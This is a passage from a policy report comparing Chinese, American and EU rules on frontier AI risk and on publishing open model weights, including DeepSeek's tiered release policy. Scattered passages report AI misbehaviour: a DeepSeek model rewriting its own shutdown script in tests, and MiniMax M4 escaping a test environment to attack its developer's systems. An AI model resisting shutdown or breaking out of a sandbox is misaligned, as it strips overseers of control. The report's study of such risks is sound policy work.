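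The closest Chinese equivalent to the American frameworks comes from outside the large companies. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 and have since produced version 2.0. In the original framework, a "yellow line" threshold is an early warning and a "red line" threshold marks an unacceptable risk. Below the yellow line, a developer can release the model with routine monitoring. Between the lines, the developer needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. Beyond the red line, it should suspend development, deployment or both.

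This framework goes further on loss of control than OpenAI's. When Shanghai AI Laboratory applied it in 2025, the laboratory assessed uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems as separate risks, in addition to cyberattacks, manipulation, and biological and chemical weapons. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, reports that the laboratory assessed about 20 Chinese and Western models and that its concerns and results resembled those of Western researchers. This is good evidence that Chinese scientists take these dangers seriously, but weaker evidence about DeepSeek or Moonshot, which have no obligation to stop at the laboratory's red lines.

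### Who writes the rules and who checks them

| Framework | Written by | Binding? | What must be public | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American company frameworks, under SB 53 | Each developer | Yes, for large developers covered by the law | The framework, and a report with each new frontier model | California's attorney general can sue; the state approves nothing |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Independent experts; each signatory then writes its own framework | The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties are binding | Summaries, where needed | The AI Office, and usually outside evaluators |
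| TC260 Framework 3.0 | TC260, under the CAC's guidance | No | Nothing | Regulators may use it as a yardstick |
| Pledge of December 2024 | An industry alliance | No | No fixed set of test results | Mainly the companies themselves |
| Shanghai–Concordia framework | A state-backed laboratory and Concordia AI | No | Nothing | Whoever adopts it |

On paper, the AI Office's powers give the EU the strongest outside check, but the office's small evaluation unit will have to rely heavily on what companies report.

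China has begun to build more capacity to check models. In February 2025 it launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, its self-described counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In July 2026 the authorities were also working on a safety benchmark for large models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists concerns including data leaks and hallucinations, which are closer to consumer protection issues than to catastrophic risks.

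Chinese courts could provide a check after harm has occurred. Official commentary on the Supreme People's Court's September opinion explains that the more autonomous a system is, the more care its developer and provider owe, as Yablonskaya (2026) reports in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*. A developer that ignored the advice on agents in TC260's framework might find it harder to prove it had taken proper care, though courts don't have to treat the framework as the standard.

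### One risk under three frameworks

Suppose a developer has trained a model that, given only a hospital's name, can find an unknown flaw in the hospital's software and use it to shut down the computers.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity if it can automate an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. This model would probably qualify, so OpenAI would need safeguards before release, such as monitoring and identity checks for users who want its full abilities. OpenAI can also treat a model as High as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it has reached that level, as it did for cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

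SB 53 would require OpenAI to follow this framework and publish a report on the model. But the law counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a criminal closely directed the model could fall outside that part of the definition, even though it would harm the patients just as much.

Under the EU Code, cyberattacks are one of the four risks that developers must assess, whether a person or the model directs the attack. The developer would compare the test results with the risk levels it had set, add safeguards, and report to the AI Office before putting the model on the market. If it judged the risk unacceptable, it would have to withhold or restrict the model. If someone later used the model to cause a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the developer would have to send a first report within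 two days of learning of the model's involvement.

Under the Shanghai–Concordia framework, assessors consider where a model will run, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities would make that harm possible. A model on a closed research network poses less danger than the same model connected to the internet. If the weights are open, assessors have to assume that an attacker could choose the setting and remove the safeguards. If a model crosses the yellow line, the framework calls for stronger safeguards and a controlled release, which is difficult to reconcile with publishing the weights. If it crosses the red line, the developer should stop, but no regulator has to enforce that decision.

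All three methods link a capability to stronger safeguards, and a careful company could reach the same decision under each. The consequences for a careless company differ more. In California it risks a lawsuit if it breaks its own published rules, and in the EU it risks a fine or the withdrawal of its model. A Chinese company that ignored the Shanghai framework would face no penalty under it, although other Chinese laws might apply if the model caused harm.

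### How often Chinese developers publish safety results

SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, looked for public safety results for 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese companies (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun). It counted a model only if it could match a published safety result to that specific model. It found such results for 31 models, or 3.6 percent, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only 9 models, or 1.1 percent, had results available at or before launch.

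The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The remaining 13 presumably had some disclosure but no result that matched the model.

The percentage is low partly because SemiAnalysis counted 857 models from nine companies over less than six years, a total that must include many smaller or specialised versions that pose little catastrophic risk. The count also goes back to 2021, before developers anywhere commonly published such results. Counting only each company's strongest models since 2025 would be a fairer test of current practice, and the same count for American developers would show how unusual the Chinese ones are.

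Companies may have tested their models without publishing the results, as SemiAnalysis acknowledged. DeepSeek reportedly runs internal tests for severe risks but does not release the results, and the CAC's filing procedure also produces test results that outsiders rarely see. Still, nine published results at launch is very few, even if most of the 857 models were minor. Someone deciding whether to download a Chinese model will usually find no safety results from its developer.

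### What China and the United States have agreed

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI risks, but they have not agreed to limit development. Their talks grew out of President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), when Xi visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to establish a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another round in November.

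The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese version refers only to AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" instead, so the American name does not mean that the talks are only about machines more capable than people.

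Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would use the dialogue to share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared methods could be useful even if the countries don't agree on limits. For example, if Chinese and American testers measured how much a model helps with cyberattacks in the same way, each side could better judge the other's results.

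After the meeting, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". Bessent added that the leaders wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This sounds broader than the November 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which concerned human control over the use of nuclear weapons. But the evidence for this agreement comes mainly from American accounts, and jacquesthibs notes that China's record is short and adds little detail.

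Neither government wants the talks to slow its own industry. Trump wrote before the September summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and China's foreign ministry had dismissed American executives' calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". Xi did call for AI to remain under human control, but Lee asks whose control he meant, since the Party also uses the idea of control to justify its hold over information.

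The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* identifies a more practical obstacle. It argues that unless both governments have agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and act on the results, the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process". The September announcements do not specify which incidents either side must report, so they would not clearly oblige Washington to tell Beijing about another break-in like the one at Hugging Face in July.

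## Why Chinese companies publish their weights and what conditions are emerging

Chinese companies publish weights mainly for commercial reasons, and the Chinese government allows this for its own reasons. Both treat openness as conditional. Some companies have always kept their best models closed, and in 2026 officials and developers began to propose limits on publishing the most capable models.

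### What the companies gain

Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024 and changed course after DeepSeek published R1. Li Zixuan, one of its product directors, has said the company realised it could become famous by giving a model away and still earn revenue from its API. Li also said that American customers "just don't accept your API" if the company behind it is Chinese, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank. A customer who runs the weights on its own machines doesn't have to send its data to China or trust the developer to keep the service running.

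Chinese developers are also short of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 percent as much as the United States, which put it two years behind. The three-month lag of the best open-weight model is a different measure, based on test scores. As Webster points out, a company with few chips struggles to serve its users while it trains its next model. If it publishes the weights, other companies can serve some of those users on their own hardware. Publishing the weights also attracts attention, which helps startups raise money and hire.

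But those other companies keep much of the revenue. In January 2026, Chinese media described a dispute over this at Alibaba, where the technical team wanted to publish weights in full and managers cared more about API income. Alibaba publishes the weights of most of its Qwen models but sold Qwen3 Max only as a hosted service. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. It already reaches a huge audience through its own apps, so it may have less use for the publicity that helped DeepSeek and Z.ai.

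### What the state gains

One benefit for the government is a larger market for Chinese chips, because once a developer publishes its weights, every Chinese chipmaker can tune its hardware and software to run that model well. The United States keeps Nvidia's best chips out of China, and Liang estimated that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia. In *Thoughts on AI Innovation and Open Source Development*, Wu (2025) of the Chinese Academy of Sciences described DeepSeek's approach as using software to make up for weak hardware.

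A developer can adapt its own model to Chinese chips without publishing the weights. MiniMax did so with M4, which it launched in December 2026 before publishing the weights. The company reports that M4 on Huawei's 950DT chip produces three times as much output as Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300. Because the comparison uses two different models, it reflects M4's efficiency more than the chip's quality.

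Open weights also make Chinese institutions less dependent on their suppliers. A ministry that uses a model hosted by a foreign provider sends its data abroad, cannot inspect the system and could lose access overnight. Cheung and Wang explain that a model hosted by a Chinese provider solves the first two problems, but the provider could still cut off the service. A ministry, bank or army unit that has the weights can run the model offline and train it further on classified data.

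The third benefit is influence abroad, especially in developing countries. In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body that promises to help poorer countries gain access to AI. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, argues that countries that adopt Chinese models will "naturally accept" the technical standards and rules that come with them.

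There is little evidence for that claim. Users had built more than 100,000 models from Qwen by 2026, and Singapore's national AI programme based a recent model on it, but neither fact shows that anyone adopted a Chinese rule. Permissive licences let users change a model's behaviour, including its political answers. China's influence may be stronger where a country also depends on Chinese companies for cloud services, chips and updates.

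### Why a censoring state tolerates it

Webster thinks officials are confident that open weights don't threaten Party rule, because they control the platforms on which people in China communicate. Someone in Chengdu could use a downloaded model to write a hundred versions of a banned leaflet, but the main obstacle has always been distribution. To reach many people, they would have to post the leaflet on services that check users' identities, monitor what they write and delete forbidden material.

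The cost of running large models is a weaker explanation for this political tolerance. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changes little, because few people have enough computing power to threaten China's security, and the United States, which has enough, already has stronger models. This argument is more persuasive for cyberattacks, where the most capable models matter most. Someone writing a political leaflet doesn't need a model with 3 trillion parameters, because a small one that runs on a laptop would do. Even for cyberattacks, criminals can rent hardware instead of buying it.

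Political restrictions in the weights help too, but they can't explain much on their own, because they vary a great deal between models and further training can remove them. The Chinese government let Z.ai publish GLM 5.2 even though the model readily writes posts critical of China. The restrictions mostly affect people who use a model without modifying it, which is probably most users, but they wouldn't stop a determined opponent of the government.

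Control of domestic platforms is therefore the best of the three explanations, though it rests on outsiders' reasoning and Webster's conversations with experts, not on any official statement. It also applies only to political speech inside China. Identity checks on Chinese social media do not stop a foreign group from using a Chinese model to attack a Chinese power company. Webster thinks it entirely possible that cyber risks will eventually lead Beijing to restrict open releases. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego made a similar prediction about cyber and biological risks in Shen (2026), *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy*.

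### Undecided, or moving towards tiers?

In August 2026, Webster argued that Beijing had not decided how to balance openness against control. Looking at the same events, the Jamestown analysts Cheung and Wang argued that it was converging on "tiered governance". Under this system, companies could publish ordinary models freely, would need a security review for the most advanced models, and would keep the most sensitive ones inside China.

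Xi's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July supports Webster's reading. Xi set out four views on AI, calling for openness and shared benefit in the first and for AI to remain secure and controllable in the second. Some observers took a line encouraging "open source and openness" as approval for open weights. Webster points out that the phrase comes from a 2017 government plan, written before large language models existed, and that Xi has paired development with security since at least 2014.

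The case for tiers rests largely on proposals by Chinese scholars. At a meeting held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three levels:

- **Basic and general-purpose technology:** the developer completes a filing and can publish.
- **Strategic and frontier technology:** export controls apply, and the developer must undergo a security assessment.
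- **Core technology affecting national security:** the developer in principle may not publish it, or may do so only within strict limits.

Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone synthesise components of chemical or biological weapons, or find flaws in computer systems. Read literally, the second condition would cover almost every good programming model, because finding flaws is an ordinary part of writing software. A workable rule would need thresholds for how serious the flaws are and how much the model helps someone find them.

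The Commerce Ministry also met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, Reuters reported in early July. Officials at the meetings suggested treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster was explaining the case for tiers to the general public. But in July Moonshot also published the weights of Kimi K3, one of China's strongest models.

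Cheung and Wang acknowledge that tiered control was still "a conversation among legal scholars" and official media, and was not yet in legislation. Their evidence shows which form new rules would probably take, but not that the government had agreed on how dangerous a model must be before companies are barred from publishing it. Webster thinks the government has yet to decide this.

### The October export-control proposal

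On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's list of technology exports that are banned or need a licence. Twenty-three concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters, and the others concern biomedicine and solar power. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the proposal reflected a "tiered and classified" approach, which supports the Jamestown reading.

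The ministries would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and require a licence to export technology that uses AI to help find software flaws. According to Wallstreetcn's *Two Ministries Plan to Ban or Restrict Exports of 40 Technologies* (2026), the ban would also cover models trained on China's "core data" and high-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or sensitive government work. An analyst quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) summed this up as a ban on "core" large models and restrictions on "important" ones.

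The effect on a company depends on how it makes the technology available abroad. The Commerce Ministry's spokesperson went through the main cases in an interview with Xinhua:

| What the company does | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Offers a restricted model abroad through an API, website or app | Not a technology export |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Not a technology export |
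| Installs a restricted model in its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence or similar |
| Installs a restricted model locally for a customer abroad | Export controls apply |
| Publishes AI technology as open source | Automatic licence or similar |
| Uses technology that is already public through open source or academic papers | Outside the controls |

The ministry says these automatic licences would let companies export almost as soon as they apply, so publishing a model could be easier than selling it to a single customer. A Chinese company that wanted to install a restricted model on the servers of a bank in Frankfurt would have to apply for an ordinary licence. If it published the same weights for the whole world, it could apparently get an automatic licence. The technology would then be public and outside the controls, and the bank could download it.

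This may be deliberate, since the ministry says it wants to encourage open source. Even so, a company would now have to apply before publishing a listed technology, so officials would know about the release in advance and could later make the licence harder to get. Catherine Thorbecke argues in her Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is still allowing open models to be released while making clear that it can stop them.

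Companies must already register exports of the listed technologies, and must continue to do so until the revised list takes effect. Under the official announcement, this covers transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad and changes that put the technology under foreign control. Companies have to name the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price. These requirements suit a contract between two companies better than a free download open to anyone.

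The public could comment until 15 November. The hardest open question is how the rules apply to a general-purpose model that can also write malicious code. If officials count such a model as banned technology, an automatic licence for open source might not help its developer, and China could block the publication of many of its strongest models. If the ban covers only specialised tools, most open releases would be unaffected. Reuters reported that the ministry describes the scope as "precise and limited" and says most AI technologies would remain freely exportable, which suggests that the ban would cover only specialised tools.

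### DeepSeek's policy, step by step

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its systemic risk policy on 3 December 2026. In it, the company commits to keep publishing weights, but makes publication depend on tests. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes the document as the first Chinese policy on frontier risks written specifically for open weights.

DeepSeek first assesses each model for four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The EU's Code of Practice lists almost the same four but also covers radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Zhao (2026), in *DeepSeek Sets a "Threshold" for Open Source*, DeepSeek's definition of loss of control includes models that copy or improve themselves, deceive people, seek power or resist changes to their goals.

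For each risk, testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The model's tendency matters because a model that can deceive people but rarely does is less dangerous than one that often does. *DeepSeek Issues AI Risk Management Policy* (Liu Xiaojie, 2026) notes that the company also considers what resources a model can use and where it will run.

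DeepSeek decides whether to publish a model's weights separately from whether to offer the model as a hosted service. Downloaded weights don't come with the service's filters, so DeepSeek switches the filters off when it tests every model it plans to publish. Concordia AI had found in November that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 percent of the time without the provider's filters and 12 percent of the time with them.

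China's content standard already requires testing models for forbidden content without filters, and DeepSeek's policy applies the same kind of test to dangerous abilities. But switching off the filters doesn't reveal everything a downloader could do, because a downloader can also train the model to stop refusing. To measure the full risk, testers would have to try training away the model's refusals to help with cyberattacks or weapons.

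The company then compares the model with two reference groups, the strongest models that anyone can download and the leading closed models. It does this separately for each risk:

| Level | Result of the comparison | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, safeguards, unfiltered tests and committee approval |
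| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | As for L2, and the red-line analysis must find a documented safety margin |

The policy's red lines, which mark unacceptable risks, draw on those in the Shanghai–Concordia framework. Before publishing an L2 model, DeepSeek must also consider a staged release and give priority to safeguards that still work after someone downloads the weights, such as removing dangerous material from the training data. *DeepSeek Rewrites the Rules* (Cheng, 2026) lists what DeepSeek's assessors must record for each harm, including how severe and how likely it is, how uncertain they are, and how much the model adds to existing dangers.

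The committee that approves L2 and L3 releases has at least seven members, drawn from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts. DeepSeek keeps the teams that evaluate models separate from those that manage releases. But company employees still make the release decision, and some of them benefit from a successful launch.

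If the committee finds the remaining risk unacceptable, the company does not release the model. It can then pause, choose another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to Phoenix's *DeepSeek Discloses AI Systemic Risk Management Policy* (2026).

### A model at L1 for one risk and L3 for another

Suppose DeepSeek has trained a model that is excellent at programming but knows little biology. For simplicity, this example scores each model from 0 to 100 for each risk, although DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and sets no fixed numerical limits.

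| Risk | New model | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 82 | 65 | 80 | L3 |
| Chemical and biological harm | 40 | 55 | 75 | L1 |
| Harmful manipulation | 60 | 58 | 78 | L2 |
| Loss of control | 30 | 45 | 60 | L1 |

The model's average is 53, below the strongest open-weight model's average of almost 56, so it would be unremarkable under a policy based on overall rankings. DeepSeek's policy puts it at L3 because of its cyber result. The company can't publish the biological part of a model and withhold the cyber part, so the highest level applies to the whole model.

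DeepSeek might still approve the model for its own website and API, where it can block requests to attack a network and close the accounts of people who keep trying. To publish the weights, it would have to show that the model stays well short of the red line for cyberattacks without those safeguards.

If DeepSeek couldn't show this, it might train the model to be worse at cyberattacks. If that lowered the score to 60, the model would be at L1 for cyberattacks but still at L2 for manipulation, so it would still need the committee's approval. DeepSeek would also have to check that a user couldn't restore the lost ability with a little further training.

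### Thresholds that move with competitors

DeepSeek's levels depend on what other companies have released, so a model can move to a lower level without becoming safer. Suppose DeepSeek shelves the model in the example, and six months later a rival publishes an open-weight model that scores 85 on cyberattacks, while the best closed model reaches 95. DeepSeek's model still scores 82, but it is now at L1 for cyberattacks and no longer needs a red-line analysis for them, although it would help an attacker as much as before.

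The reasoning is that a release should be judged only by the danger it adds. If criminals can already download a stronger model, withholding a weaker one protects few people and deprives researchers, businesses and network defenders of a useful tool. This is a good argument for a single release by a careful company. OpenAI also considers rivals' releases under its framework, but only as an exception, whereas DeepSeek classifies every model by comparing it with other companies' releases.

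The argument is weaker when several companies follow the same rule. The least careful company would set the standard for the rest, because its release lowers the assessed risk level of every later model. A model with a slightly lower score can also add real danger if it is much cheaper to run, since more people can use it. DeepSeek asks its assessors to consider a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, which should catch some of these cases if the assessors take it seriously for models at L1.

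L3 may also apply less often than its prominence suggests. The best open-weight models still trail the best closed ones by months, and a DeepSeek model would have to close that gap in at least one of the four areas to reach L3. If it trailed Kimi K3.1 Pro on every risk, it would be at L1 for all of them and need no committee approval. So the policy will constrain DeepSeek most when it leads other open-weight developers, and L2 is likely to matter more than L3.

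A fixed red line that applied at every level would remove much of this weakness. A company would then withhold a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, whatever its rivals had done. The drawback is that DeepSeek might withhold a model when a competitor's equivalent was already on thousands of machines.

Outsiders will have some means of checking whether DeepSeek follows its policy. The company promises to use each model card, the public document describing a model, to confirm that it has assessed the model, summarise the results and explain why it decided to release the model. That would be a clear improvement, since Chinese developers have rarely published safety results at launch. But DeepSeek doesn't commit to publishing its full analysis of the safety margin for L3 models, where outsiders would most want to see it. The policy is also voluntary, and Liu Xiaojie doubts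 that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit.

### How Kimi, GLM-5.3 and MiniMax M4 reached the public

Moonshot usually sells access to a new model before it publishes the weights. It launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and uploaded the weights 11 days later, a day ahead of schedule. The interval for Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 days. The October export proposal came between the two releases and seems to have made almost no difference to the timing. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is further evidence that companies kept publishing. According to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), its weights were public by 22 October, less than a week after the ministries announced the proposal.

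This delay gives a developer some time to find problems while it can still withdraw the model. It also prevents anyone else from selling the model for nearly two weeks, so it isn't necessarily a safety measure. In both cases, Moonshot committed to a release date without making release conditional on the model passing particular tests.

MiniMax launched M4 on 3 December but says it will publish the weights only after internal and outside safety evaluations, which it hopes to finish within weeks, according to TrustList's *MiniMax M4* (2026). The company had reason to be careful, because in its own tests the model broke modern encryption schemes that had no publicly known break and found many serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source code. The model also combined flaws to escape from a test environment and attack MiniMax's own systems, as Ma reports. The company strengthened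 its defences in response.

MiniMax has also reduced some cyber abilities in the public version and plans to offer them separately to a few approved research institutions in China. Anthropic did something similar in April, when it limited Claude Mythos to selected American organisations because of the model's hacking abilities. Both arrangements give defenders in the company's own country access first, while foreign hospitals and power companies have to wait for the public version or do without.

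The approach is harder to sustain with open weights. Anthropic can keep refusing requests while it hosts a model, but MiniMax will lose control of M4 once it publishes the weights. If MiniMax has only trained the model not to use certain abilities, users may be able to restore them. If it has removed the underlying knowledge, restoring them would take more data and computing power. The outside evaluators could test this before the release by trying to retrain the public version.

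If M4's cyber abilities match its general standing among open-weight models, it would be at L2 or L3 on DeepSeek's scale, and DeepSeek's rules would require a red-line analysis and committee approval before publication. MiniMax has promised evaluations but has not publicly committed to either step. It expects to finish the evaluations within weeks, so it evidently expects M4 to pass. What it would do with a bad result is still unknown.

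## How American and European policy treats open weights, including Chinese ones

Neither the United States nor the EU requires developers to get permission before publishing a model's weights. The US government encourages American companies to publish theirs and discourages the use of Chinese models. The EU applies the same rules to models from every country, with lighter duties for open models unless they are powerful enough to pose a systemic risk.

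### American support for publishing weights

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 lets developers decide whether to publish their models' weights. It calls on the government to support open models, for instance by helping startups and universities get computing power. The administration reasoned that open models could become the standard in business and research worldwide, and wanted those models to be American.

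In January 2025 the Biden administration's Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The rule exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. DeepSeek's policy now makes a similar comparison between each new model and what people can already download.

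In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. It has not issued new controls on weights. Its November 2026 export rule concerns chips and requires foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*).

An American developer therefore needs no export licence to publish weights, and would not have needed one under the Biden rule. China's October proposal is stricter on this point because it would require a licence, though an automatic one.

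### Which limits on Chinese models are law

The main federal restriction is section 1532 of the annual defence policy act, which became law in December 2025. It bars the Pentagon from using or buying AI from DeepSeek, from its parent company High Flyer, or from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea more generally, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) adds that contractors may not use these tools either, though the defence secretary can grant waivers for purposes such as research and evaluation. A separate section covers the intelligence agencies.

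Because the ban depends on who developed the AI, a contractor can't avoid it by running DeepSeek's weights on its own servers. The law firm Freshfields warns that contractors will have to investigate where their AI came from and who owns the developer. That is difficult if another company has retrained and renamed the model.

Texas, New York and Virginia banned DeepSeek from state government devices in early 2025. The bans mainly targeted the app and don't restrict private companies.

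The Entity List is a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that Americans may not supply with certain goods or technology without a licence. A listing restricts what Americans send to an organisation, not what they download from it, although it may deter cautious customers. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) says a listing would effectively block American access to a Chinese laboratory's models, but the case of Z.ai suggests otherwise. Cloudflare has sold access to one of Z.ai's models even though the company has been on the list since January 2025.

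In July 2026 the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of copying American models through large-scale distillation. New listings seemed certain, according to Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that three American security agencies made similar accusations against six Chinese developers in September. But by mid-October the government had put no company on the list over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

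| Measure | Status | Does it cover downloaded weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1532 of the defence act | Law | Yes, for the Pentagon and its contractors |
| State bans on government devices | In force in several states | Mainly aimed at the app |
| Entity List | Z.ai is listed; no listings over distillation by mid-October 2026 | No |
| Public disclosure by American companies | Under discussion in November 2026 | Yes |
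| Ban on importing Chinese AI | Bill introduced in January 2025, not law | Probably |

The disclosure plan would make companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Airbnb, for example, would have to disclose that its customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Officials saw this as a way to discourage Chinese AI without angering industry or Beijing, but it was unclear whether the idea had much support, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Customers would learn little about their own risk from the model's name unless they also knew who runs the model and whether their data leave the country.

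Two House committees argued for stronger action in a joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published on 20 November. The committees' chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. They worry that American companies are coming to depend in the same way on models whose developers answer to Beijing. They expect the models to be harder to replace than the equipment, because anyone can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product.

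The comparison with Huawei is weaker on dependence. Huawei could stop servicing its equipment, but a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever its developer does. Dependence is more of a problem for customers who want the next version, which may come with a stricter licence or not be available abroad.

The committees also found that no American open-weight model competes with the Chinese ones on price and performance, and their first recommendation is to build one. A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

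### The AI Act's exemption for open models

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source general-purpose models from some documentation requirements. To qualify, a developer must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model, and must publish its weights and information about its architecture and use.

| Duty | Closed model | Qualifying open model | Any model with systemic risk |
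|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment, incident reports and security | No | No | Yes |

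Under guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025, a model with published weights does not qualify if its licence limits it to research or non-commercial use, or restricts use above a certain number of users. The developer also can't charge for the model, though it can sell a hosted version alongside the free one.

DeepSeek-R1 has a permissive licence that would probably meet these conditions. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 is a less clear case. Its one requirement is attribution, which the guidelines allow, but it applies only above a size threshold. Some newer Chinese licences would probably fail because, according to the House committees, they make large commercial users negotiate a separate agreement.

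The exemption assumes that an open release already gives the public much of the information that the documents would contain. This reasoning doesn't extend to systemic risk, since being able to inspect a model that helps people attack hospitals doesn't make it less dangerous. The Act's preamble also notes that complying may be harder after an open release.

Developers can estimate whether a model exceeds the Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> training operations by multiplying three numbers: the parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word), the tokens in its training data, and six. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model of December 2024:

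6 × (3.7 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (1.48 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>

This is about a third of the threshold. A model with twice as many active parameters, trained on twice as much text, would exceed it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its abilities or reach, and a developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no such risk.

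### What a Chinese developer owes when Europeans download its model

Suppose Moonshot uploads a model to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing weights, and a company in Lyon downloads it to build a chatbot. The AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and offering a free download as part of a business counts as doing so. Moonshot would need at least the copyright policy and the summary of training data. If the model posed a systemic risk, Moonshot would also have to notify the Commission, appoint a representative in the EU and carry out the full risk assessment.

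The company in Lyon is responsible for its chatbot, which includes telling users that they are talking to a machine. Under the Commission's guidelines, it takes over Moonshot's duties for the model only if its own retraining uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

A developer can also exclude the EU from a model's licence, as Tencent has done with some of its Hunyuan models. If a European company builds such a model into a product anyway, the guidelines treat that company as the model's provider, so it takes on the provider's duties.

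The AI Office can order Moonshot to withdraw a model. Moonshot or Hugging Face could then take down the official page, but nobody could delete the copies already made. The office would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no staff or property in Europe. It has more leverage over Alibaba, which sells cloud services there. National authorities can also act against European companies whose products break the Act.

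The voluntary Code of Practice reflects the same difficulty. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that the Code encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards and documentation before releasing an open model, because they can hardly monitor it afterward. A Chinese developer that ignores the Code and has no European business to lose would do this work largely out of goodwill.

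### Why the orders against DeepSeek's app do not reach the model

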